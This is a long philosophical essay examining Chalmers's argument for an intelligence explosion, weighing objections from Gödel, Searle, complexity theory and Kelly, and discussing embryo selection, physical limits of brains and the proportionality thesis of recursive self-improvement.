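Chalmers specified that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, to make clear what an opponent has to deny. Few scientists would appeal to miracles, but an opponent could appeal to luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. On the first, there is a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. On the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces intelligent life. Under either hypothesis,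 anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, because they could not have observed any other outcome. This is called an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Suppose a coin toss decides whether 10 people or 1,000 people come into existence, and you are one of them. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist, so your existence is no evidence about how the coin landed. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people, so you should think 1,000 people a hundred times as likely as 10. Applied to evolution, it multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10^1000, which would outweigh any fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will distrust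 such a strong conclusion based on almost no observation. The assumption also implies that we should be certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if we start by giving that any chance at all.

Without the self-indication assumption, the best evidence about how easily intelligence evolves comes from animals outside the human line, because the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to develop memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and one named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Coombs and Trestman (2025) argue in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution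 of brains and cognition* that vertebrates, cephalopods (the octopus's group) and arthropods (which include insects) all evolved complex brains and cognition independently. So evolving a crow's intelligence from a worm's nervous system probably didn't take an astronomical amount of luck.

The animal evidence is only a partial reply, because Shulman lists three possibilities that it leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily. The last stretch, from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human, may be very hard. Or the wormlike common ancestor may have had an improbably good brain design, which all these lineages inherited. No other species has reached the human level, but that is weak evidence that reaching it is hard, because the first species to get there tends to take over the niche and drive its rivals extinct.

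The timing of evolution provides another clue to how hard intelligence is to produce. If people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we look only at those who succeed, each hard lock will have taken them about a quarter of an hour, even one that would normally take a million years. A similar amount of time will be left at the end. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, so by the same reasoning the improbable steps on the way to humans were probably around a billion years apart, and only a handful could have fitted in. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The physicist Brandon Carter concluded from the same dates that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve than most planets have, because if it usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared on Earth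 much earlier. Both conclusions may be right if the improbable steps came before there were brains, and engineers don't have to repeat early steps such as the origin of life.

Engineers also can't simply rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom use a deliberately high estimate of about 10^25 neurons alive in the world's animals, roughly a tenth of them in insects. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. When they wrote, computers were getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years, and a century at that pace would barely reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but nobody knows how much computation that would save.

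The evolutionary argument gives moderate support to the equivalence premise. It suggests that intelligence isn't extremely hard to find, but confidence that engineers will find it requires other evidence. The emulation argument doesn't depend on how hard intelligence is to find, because the human brain already exists and people can study it, even if it arose by a one-in-10^1000 fluke.

### Gödel, symbols and understanding

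In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that this statement is true while a machine following the rules cannot prove it, so no machine can equal a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument, and *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) still uses it against the idea that the mind is a computer. A common reply is that a person can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Nobody knows whether rules as complicated as those that might describe a human mathematician are consistent.

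Chalmers replies differently, arguing that the case for superintelligence does not require the machine to be a computer. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he agrees that these processes are physical. If he is right, people might build a device that uses them too. This preserves the equivalence premise but limits it considerably, since none of the computers that run today's AI could then ever match a person.

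The Riemann proof makes Lucas and Penrose's objection matter less, though it doesn't refute it. A computer did much of the work on one of the hardest problems in mathematics, apparently without the special insight that they attribute to people. But a proof in Lean follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules, and they accept that machines can do that kind of mathematics.

Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, argued in 1972 that people don't think by applying explicit rules to symbols, as the AI programs of the time did. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus left room for the brain to be a different sort of machine, such as a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of its connections. Language models are networks of this sort, so Dreyfus's objection, which was a good one in 1972, has much less force against the AI of 2026.

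The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that a system could imitate human behaviour perfectly and still have no mind. In 1980, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, so well that people outside the room think he understands them. In 1981, Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation and looks up the right one. Chalmers believes that a system with the brain's internal computational structure would also have a mind, but his argument here doesn't depend on that, because he defines intelligence by behaviour alone. If the man in the room could answer every question in chemistry, people could use his answers to make working drugs whether or not he understood them. Chalmers's definition leaves open whether such a machine would have a mind, which would still matter to anyone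 deciding how to treat it.

Chalmers finds it harder to dismiss the form of dualism in which something nonphysical helps to control behaviour. If people could neither emulate nor create that nonphysical part, human-level AI might be impossible. He doesn't consider the matter settled. He is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this kind. Even if consciousness does affect behaviour, he sees little reason to think its role couldn't be emulated.

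### The claim that learning would take too long

A more recent objection accepts that thinking is a form of computation, but denies that anyone could find the right program in a realistic amount of time. To make the case, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They make her job as easy as they can:

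- She can draw perfect, error-free examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.
- She can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that meets her goal definitely exists and fits in her computer's memory.
- She needs only a modest chance of finding a program that is slightly better than random guessing.

Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. A random guess is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. Under the last condition, Dr. Ingenia needs a program A whose response A(s) falls in B_s with probability at least |B_s|/|B| + ε, where ε may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that no method can find such a program in a time that grows manageably with the complexity of the situations.

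The proof is by contradiction and uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. Someone receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They have to work out which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could feed it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If it beat chance, a short, fast program that predicts every label correctly must exist, and if it didn't, there is almost certainly no such program. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no fast learning method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", whose likeness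 to people will break down under rigorous testing.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the step where the proof uses labelled strings to represent human behaviour. The strings can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns that cryptographers design to be unlearnable. Human behaviour has far more structure. For instance, a person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules. A method might therefore learn human behaviour very well and fail completely on the strings, without any contradiction. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

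Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things computers can already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced by "the correct labels for photographs", the same proof implies that computers can't learn to classify the pictures in the ImageNet collection, though they have done so since 2012. It even implies that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Results about the hardest possible cases are often a poor guide to the cases people care about. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, which shows that training even a three-unit neural network is intractable in the worst case. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of connections. The theorem is still a reason for caution, because training is not guaranteed to find a setting of the connections that works, even when one exists.

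Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that human behaviour is learnable, and it may not be. But a proof that it is unlearnable would need an exact mathematical definition of "human-like", and it would have to rule out learning methods that happen to suit human behaviour, as some networks happen to suit natural images.

Even a corrected theorem would not rule out other routes to human-level AI. Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people, while a human-level AI only has to perform as well as they do. Developers can reward a model for proofs that pass a checker, whether or not any human would have written them. Brain emulation doesn't involve learning from examples of behaviour.

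Human evolution also counts against the view that machines cannot match human intelligence. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers someone who believes that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. Evolution is a physical process and did produce it, so that person must either accept that Earth was exponentially lucky or doubt that P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproven belief that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Guerzhoy would rather doubt P ≠ NP. A simpler explanation is that producing human-level language was never intractable.

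### Language models and other machines

Much of the current scepticism concerns language models rather than machines in general. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains that Yudkowsky talks about the dangers of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would build it. He compares this to a bioethics conference lecture on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, where the audience would want to know why the speaker thinks anybody can clone one. Newport's evidence is that the best coding models of the time struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. That evidence soon went out of date. The Riemann proof alone runs to 17 million lines of code.

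A commenter called Steven, who works on AI safety, replied to Newport that a stall in the models would have been bad news for language models but not necessarily for AI. He also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. But he argues that brains run on algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, "not magic", and that researchers will look for another approach if this one fails.

Another commenter objected that something can be physically possible and still far beyond our abilities. Mind reading ought to be possible too, since brains are physical, yet we seem nowhere near it. This is a good objection to expecting brain emulation soon, but it is weaker against AI as a whole, because machines already do a good deal of what brains do.

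Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they claim, which makes it easier to see which machines each one covers. Penrose's argument, if correct, applies to every ordinary computer, while the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" applies to a particular design. As Guerzhoy interprets it, the phrase likens them to much simpler programs that predict each word from the previous few. Such programs can't add two arbitrary numbers, but large neural networks can represent far more.

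Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models lack a model of how the world works. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim that a big enough network could contain such a model but might not be able to learn it from text alone. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments come down to similar claims about learning. If they are right, developers need different data or training methods, but the equivalence premise is unaffected.

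### From philosophy to measurement

In 2010, Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. The case that machines could match human intelligence had to rest on brains and evolution, because no machine was worth comparing with a person across a wide range of work. Such machines now exist, and researchers can compare them directly with professionals, as the Remote Labor Index does.

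Several of the old objections have become testable as a result. Anyone who thinks that quantum processes, a nonphysical mind or computational complexity will keep machines below the human level must also think there is some task that people can do and machines can't. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this more openly than most, since they predict that careful tests will keep exposing large errors however much the models improve. Today's models still make strange mistakes, so the prediction hasn't been refuted. But critics now have to say which tasks machines will remain unable to do, and machines have since done many of the tasks on earlier lists. No test of behaviour can answer Searle's and Block's objection, because they allow that a machine's behaviour could be perfect.

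One machine that matched an average person across cognitive work would prove the equivalence premise, but the failure of any particular machine, or of language models altogether, would not disprove it. Guerzhoy expects that if machines ever reach human-level language, someone will demonstrate it before anyone proves it possible. The premise seems likely to be true, and more likely than it did in 2010, because the evidence for it now includes progress with actual machines as well as the existence of brains.

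## Whether intelligence can be raised above the human level

A machine that matched an average person would still be far behind the best mathematicians and engineers. Under the extension premise, people can improve the method that produced it until the resulting machines surpass those experts. That can happen only if the method keeps improving after it reaches the human level and if minds better than ours can exist.

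### Extendible methods

Chalmers begins by observing that every new computing product soon becomes obsolete because someone makes a better one. He expects the same to happen to human-level AI. His argument relies on the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

1. If people build human-level AI, they will build it by an extendible method.
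2. If they build it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield greater-than-human AI.

Premises 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible", so an opponent has to attack premise 1. Whether premise 1 holds depends on how people build the machine.

Sexual reproduction is the standard way to produce human-level intelligence, but it isn't obvious that improving the method would produce greater intelligence. Chalmers remarks that better sex doesn't lead to genius babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once a simulated brain behaves like the original, making the simulation more accurate only brings it closer to the same person.

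Emulation could still help people find an extendible method, which Chalmers thinks is enough for his argument. Researchers could run emulated scientists on faster hardware or in large teams, and could also edit the emulations. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reprints a list from Bostrom's book, gives the example of adding neurons to one area of a simulated cortex, or making them more excitable, to see what happens. That would be very hard to try in a living brain.

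Chalmers thinks the other routes are probably extendible from the start. Programmers can improve almost any program. If a machine reached the human level through learning, developers could improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. They could extend artificial evolution, which breeds programs by variation and selection, in much the same way. Muehlhauser and Salamon, as summarized on LessWrong, give further reasons, including more computing power, faster communication between a system's parts and the ease of copying and editing software.

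Machine learning produced the leading systems of 2026, and developers are still extending it. Anthropic's score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled from one version of its model to the next. This supports premise 1, but a method that has been easy to improve for years can become hard to improve. Human-level AI only has to match an average person, while greater-than-human AI has to surpass the most intelligent one, so the improvements have to continue through the whole range of ability between them. Chalmers assumes in his definition that they will.

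Language models might have trouble exceeding the human level because they first learn by predicting text that people wrote. A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce people's mistakes along with their insights. It might know more than any one person, since it would have learned from millions of them, but on any single problem it could get stuck near the level of the best human writers. If language models were trained only to imitate, they might be no more extendible than emulations. But developers also reward them for correct answers, such as proofs that pass a checker, and the best human answer doesn't limit that kind of training.

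### Physical room above the brain

The brain has physical limits that computers don't share. According to a list that AI Impacts reprints, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. A brain can perform little more than a hundred steps in sequence each second, so it has to do a huge number of things at once.

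A neuron does much more each time it fires than a processor does in one cycle, so the ten-million-fold ratio between their rates doesn't mean that a computer could think ten million times faster than a person. By the estimates that Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012, simulating one neuron takes between 1,000 and 1.2 million operations per second. A processor that performed one operation per cycle could therefore simulate about two million neurons in real time with the simplest model, or fewer than two thousand with the detailed one, while a brain has nearly 100 billion. The ratio matters most for long calculations in which each step depends on the one before, because working in parallel doesn't speed those up. Even a large gain in speed doesn't by itself improve the quality of thought, as Vinge's fast-thinking dog shows.

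Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres per second, whereas computer parts can communicate at the speed of light. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain has to be less than about 60 centimetres across, but an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet. Our brains are much smaller than that limit because they have to fit inside a skull and run on the energy from our food, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Kaj Sotala points out that a digital mind can also move to more powerful hardware, but people can't drastically upgrade their brains.

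Extra neurons or processors seem to improve thinking only if they are well organised. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and only humans have built telescopes and written symphonies, which suggests that fairly small changes in size and wiring can make an enormous difference. But size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since sperm whales have brains about five times the size of ours and haven't built telescopes.

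A trained program can also be copied as often as the hardware allows, whereas a new human takes decades to train. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI pooling their memories so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Together they would be a formidable collective superintelligence, though no copy would reason better than the original. Pooling memories requires the copies to store them in a shared format, so Bostrom doesn't expect the first brain emulations to be able to do it.

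Two items on the list relate more directly to quality. People can hold only four or five things in working memory at once, and a machine that could hold thousands might see at once relationships that we have to work out slowly on paper. People also have specialised brain circuits for vision, which is why seeing feels effortless even though it takes a lot of computation. A mind with equally good circuits for engineering or programming might find those just as easy. Both ideas are plausible but much more speculative than the comparison of speeds, since nobody knows what the engineering equivalent of a visual cortex would look like.

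The physical evidence is therefore strong for speed and collective superintelligence, and weaker for quality superintelligence. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also separates speed from quality. It says that physics permits geniuses who think at least tens of thousands of times faster than humans, and treats better thinking as a further gain.

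### Raising human intelligence

Enhancing people might also raise intelligence above today's human level. This route doesn't require anyone to build a human-level machine first, because it starts with minds that already work. Chalmers includes it as a separate path and defines "greater than human" relative to people as they are now, so the standard doesn't rise as people are enhanced.

The method closest to practical use is embryo selection. Couples who have in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produce several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a polygenic score, a prediction of some trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score.

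Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much selecting embryos could raise IQ, a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A blog post about their paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), describes their simulation of 10 million couples. They assumed that the genetic scores of one couple's embryos would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that scientists would know the effects of all the common genetic variants that influence IQ. If the best of n embryos is typically k standard deviations above the average, the average gain is then 7.5 × k points.

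| Selection | Standard deviations above average | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | | less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | | less than 130 |

The returns from selecting among more embryos diminish quickly. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only about 7 IQ points, and IVF rarely yields close to 100. Repeating the selection over several generations raises intelligence much more than choosing once from a larger batch.

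Real gains would be smaller, because nobody can predict IQ from DNA nearly as well as the simulation assumed. The gain is proportional to the square root of the share of variation that a genetic score explains. In a UC Davis article, Emily Merchant says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 percent among siblings and almost none among people of colour. The sibling figure is the relevant one, because parents would be choosing between sibling embryos. The square root of 5 percent is about 0.22, so such a score would give roughly a fifth of the gain from perfect prediction.

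The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated that choosing from 10 embryos could add at most 9 IQ points using common variants, and about 3 points with the best genetic score available in 2016. The estimate fell below one point once Gwern included the chance that the best embryo would not survive freezing or would fail to implant. A more recent analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives 6 points for 10 embryos. It compares this with the 8-point average difference between one person's scores on two tests taken 30 days apart.

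Several companies sell this kind of screening anyway, including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus (Live Science, 2026). According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Orchid reports only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ. Screening can cost up to $50,000, not including IVF. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos and helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds.

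Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that current evidence doesn't support the scores' accuracy, safety or clinical value, especially for complicated traits like IQ. She also worries that parents who select for one trait could unknowingly select for a disease. The companies reply that they have validated their estimates carefully. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* compares Nucleus's trait tests to Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

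This dispute matters a great deal to parents but much less to the extension premise. Even if the companies are right, a gain of several IQ points would leave nearly every child well within the normal human range. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

They thought the effects could be much larger if scientists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Laboratories could then select the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos, and repeat, a process known as iterated embryo selection. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes their estimate that each round would take six months or less, so ten rounds would take about five years. *SRG 4*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his view that genetic technologies might produce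 a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

That would satisfy the extension premise without any AI, but there are good reasons for doubt. Gwern guesses that the first such embryos might cost $1 million to $100 million, and that the technique may not be feasible for decades because it depends on many laboratory breakthroughs. A gain of 130 points is almost nine standard deviations. Nobody has observed people anywhere near that level, so nobody knows whether the effects of the variants would still add up.

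### Why the human route is slow

Generation time is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. For enhanced humans, it's at least 20 years, because a child has to grow up and train before doing any research. Iterated embryo selection shortens the genetic part of the cycle but not childhood. If a clinic perfected it tomorrow, the first enhanced scientists would start work in the late 2040s, and anyone born through a better technique they invented would start around 2070.

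AI developers already release new models months apart. Sixty years is enough for at most three generations of enhanced scientists, but for 120 generations of models at six months each. Human enhancement would need far larger gains per generation to keep up. Enhanced people could still matter by helping to build AI, especially if building it proved too hard for unenhanced people.

A reader commenting on *SRG 4* replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's famous passage and asked whether an ultraintelligent person would also set off an intelligence explosion. Another reader answered that even someone far more gifted than the mathematician John von Neumann wouldn't have the time or memory to become an expert in every field. A third pointed out that a wasp could be far cleverer than all other wasps and still be unable to build a computer. The wasp's limitation could apply to machines too, since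 a machine better than its maker might still be unable to make something better than itself. Limits on time and memory apply more to people, because software can be copied and given more storage.

Surgeons could put brain–computer interfaces in adults, so this approach avoids the wait for children to grow up. Implants already help some patients communicate or control robot arms. But Bostrom, as *SRG 4* summarises him, thinks they are unlikely to produce superintelligence. Brain surgery is risky, and healthy people already have good ways to exchange information with a computer. The human eye can send the brain about 10 million bits per second. We are limited by how fast we can make sense of information, and a faster connection wouldn't change that. Sending ideas directly from one brain to another also looks infeasible, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

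An implant could in principle also do some of the thinking. But the more thinking it did, the more the project would resemble building an AI and putting it inside someone's head. Chalmers suspects that enhancement will be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because any system with a biological core would still be limited by the slow speed of neurons and perhaps by some features of the brain's design.

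Bostrom argues that having several paths to superintelligence makes people more likely to reach it. A reader of *SRG 4* objected that there aren't really many paths, and that they aren't independent. The objection largely holds for the paths considered here. Embryo selection and implants both look too weak or too slow to reach superintelligence on their own, so most of the case for the extension premise depends on machines.

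### Whether humans are near a limit

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, asks what evidence we have that humans aren't the limit of intelligence. He argues that speed and other physical quantities have limits, so intelligence probably has one too, and it might be only slightly above the human level.

Chalmers agrees that there is probably some limit to intelligence. But the extension premise requires only that this limit be above the most intelligent human, and the brain's physical constraints make that likely. Human heads have to pass through the birth canal, and human brains have to run on about 20 watts. A limit that evolution reached under those conditions needn't apply to a machine in a warehouse.

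A subtler version of the objection is that human intelligence might be a local maximum. Much better minds might be possible but unreachable by gradual improvement, because every small change to a mind like ours might make it worse. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in so many ways that it's unlikely every change would be for the worse. Designers can also jump to a completely different design, which evolution can't do.

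Board games provide a direct test. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and no examples of human play. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the earlier DeepMind program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. A related program, AlphaZero, then taught itself chess and shogi and beat the strongest existing programs at both.

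People have played Go for more than two thousand years, and professionals train from childhood. Yet a self-taught program passed them within days and did not level off near their standard, so they were not close to the limit of what is possible. The result also shows that a method that learns without human examples can pass the human level with no sign of a barrier there.

Part of the program's advantage was speed, which let it examine many possible continuations before each move. Without that search, its network was weaker than the version that beat Lee. But professionals have since adopted some of the Go programs' opening moves, including an early corner invasion that they had long considered a mistake. They could understand the move once they saw it, so lack of time to calculate wasn't the only reason they had missed it.

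Go is still an unusually favourable case. A computer can play millions of games against itself, and every game has a definite result. No one can practise medicine or diplomacy that way. Mathematics is more like Go, because a computer can check a proof. We have good evidence that humans are not near the limit in fields where a machine can easily check its own work. For other kinds of thinking, the evidence comes mostly from the physical comparison.

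Even in Go, a superhuman program can have strange gaps in its play. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, in 14 of 15 games. He used a strategy that another program had discovered by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. In normal play KataGo was far stronger than any human, yet it failed to detect that he was slowly surrounding its stones.

### One ability or many

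Kelly's more basic complaint is that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He asks the reader to rank a mixed group of animals, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, by intelligence. Nobody can, because they are good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly thinks intelligence is a large collection of separate abilities, and engineering always involves trade-offs between them. He expects machines to exceed us in many ways, but no single machine to exceed us in all of them, just as no machine today can outdo an average person at every physical task.

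The AI researcher François Chollet argued similarly in 2017 that intelligence is always suited to particular problems, a particular body and particular surroundings, so a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive for long. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from language, tools and institutions rather than from the individual brain, so a better brain on its own would achieve less than people expect.

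Kelly's two objections are hard to reconcile. If there is no single scale of intelligence, humans can't be at the top of it. Kelly himself puts the human mind in a corner of the space of possible minds, which leaves plenty of room elsewhere. His point about trade-offs is better, but it applies mainly when resources are fixed. A penknife's tools are worse than full-sized ones because they have to fit in a pocket, but a workshop has room for all the full-sized tools. Likewise, a large AI system could include many specialised parts and use whichever one a task called for.

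Chollet is right that people depend heavily on their surroundings, but machines can use many of the same ones. Today's models have learned from a great deal of human writing, and they can run software and search the internet. His argument is more persuasive about how much a superintelligence could accomplish than about whether people could build one.

Chalmers replies with a version of his argument that does not assume a single scale of intelligence. It requires only a capacity G whose growth leads to further growth in G, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G.

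Let G(x) be a positive number that measures how much of the capacity system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system x can create. Chalmers assumes that G′ is greater than G for people. He also assumes that whenever G(a) is greater than G(b), G′(a)/G′(b) is at least G(a)/G(b).

Suppose we create a machine with δ times our G, where δ is greater than 1. It must then be at least δ times as good as we are at creating systems with G. Since we could create the first machine, it can create a second with at least δ times its own G. After n rounds, G is at least δⁿ times the human level. If each machine has 10 percent more G than its maker, so that δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds.

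The link between G and H can be much looser. For any level of H, some level of G must guarantee it, but nothing more is needed. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, reaching it would take 73 rounds instead of 49. The argument doesn't require ranking a squirrel against an octopus, or saying how intelligent either is.

Programming skill is a natural candidate for G. A system that programs better can write better training software, find more of its bugs and build better tools for running experiments. All of this should help it make a successor that programs better still. People can already build systems that write code their builders couldn't have written, as the Riemann proof shows. Whether each gain in skill brings a proportionate gain in the next system is a question about the amplification premise.

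Now let H be scientific reasoning. Like programming, it involves breaking a problem into parts, keeping track of assumptions and working out why something failed. But the correlation could still fail. Programmers can test within seconds whether their code works, while scientists also have to decide which questions are worth asking and how to interpret ambiguous results. A system that learned from quick tests might improve only at the parts of science that have them. Fable 5's weak result on the TASTE test, which asked models to pick the better of two research proposals, is a warning sign.

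People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers cautions that this needn't hold for artificial systems, which may lack the common causes that link abilities in people. A calculator, for example, excels at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The correlation might also hold for a while and then stop, if scientific reasoning came to depend on something that no amount of programming skill could supply.

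Chalmers has two answers. The correlation only has to hold for one type of system that people can build. And G can bring H indirectly, through the ability to create systems with H, just as a programmer who knows little chemistry might write a program that is very good at it.

The second answer helps a lot, but the programmer still needs a way to tell which program is good at chemistry. A test suite can measure programming skill in an afternoon, whereas the test of scientific judgement is whether the research works out, which may take years. So even if programming skill grew quickly and scientific reasoning eventually followed, the delay could be long.

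## Whether more intelligent systems would build still better ones

The first greater-than-human AI might be only slightly more intelligent than the best human, far short of superintelligence. According to the amplification premise, machines could close that gap themselves, because each one could build a better successor. Chalmers broke this reasoning into steps, which makes it easier to see where someone could object.

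### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues by induction, which works like a row of dominoes that all fall if the first one falls and each knocks over the next. Call the first greater-than-human system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s.

1. If there is greater-than-human AI, there is an AI₁.
2. Absent defeaters, every system in the series creates a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself.
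3. If the series goes on for long enough, it reaches superintelligence.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 3 is safe if superintelligence means a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, on a scale that fits our ordinary judgements. Chalmers adds the condition on the scale because the argument will almost certainly fail on some other scales, such as a logarithmic one.

Premise 2 depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers needs this to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many rounds of design as it takes to reach superintelligence.

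The thesis could fail because of diminishing returns. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ... approaches about 1.21, so intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it started, however many rounds there are.

A slower decline changes the result a lot. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, intelligence levels off at about 2.65 times its starting point. If the gains are instead 10 percent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, intelligence never levels off, but it takes about 620 rounds to double. So we need to know how fast returns diminish as well as whether they do.

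Chalmers defends the thesis briefly. He suggests that a machine 10 percent better at design would probably make many kinds of breakthroughs, so the next gain might be well over 10 percent. He also points out that a fairly small advantage in design ability over the average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

Thorstad replies that the Turing example is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. It is also far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves. These are good criticisms of the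 example, and they leave the thesis unsupported, but they don't show that it is false.

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that "can become explosive". He had no way to measure this threshold. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), who quote him in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that a language model might cross it by becoming able to simulate and evaluate its own workings, but they find no evidence that today's models can do this fully. They also report that models that revise their own answers without any outside check usually stop improving after a few rounds. This is a bigger problem for a system working alone on itself than for one that builds a new system and tests it, which is how human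 researchers make progress without being able to simulate their own brains.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, which corresponds to an "intelligence fizzle", grows steadily if k is slightly above 1, and explodes if k is far above 1. In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by recalcitrance (how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes). An explosion therefore requires a lot of design effort while recalcitrance stays low.

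### A model of the growth

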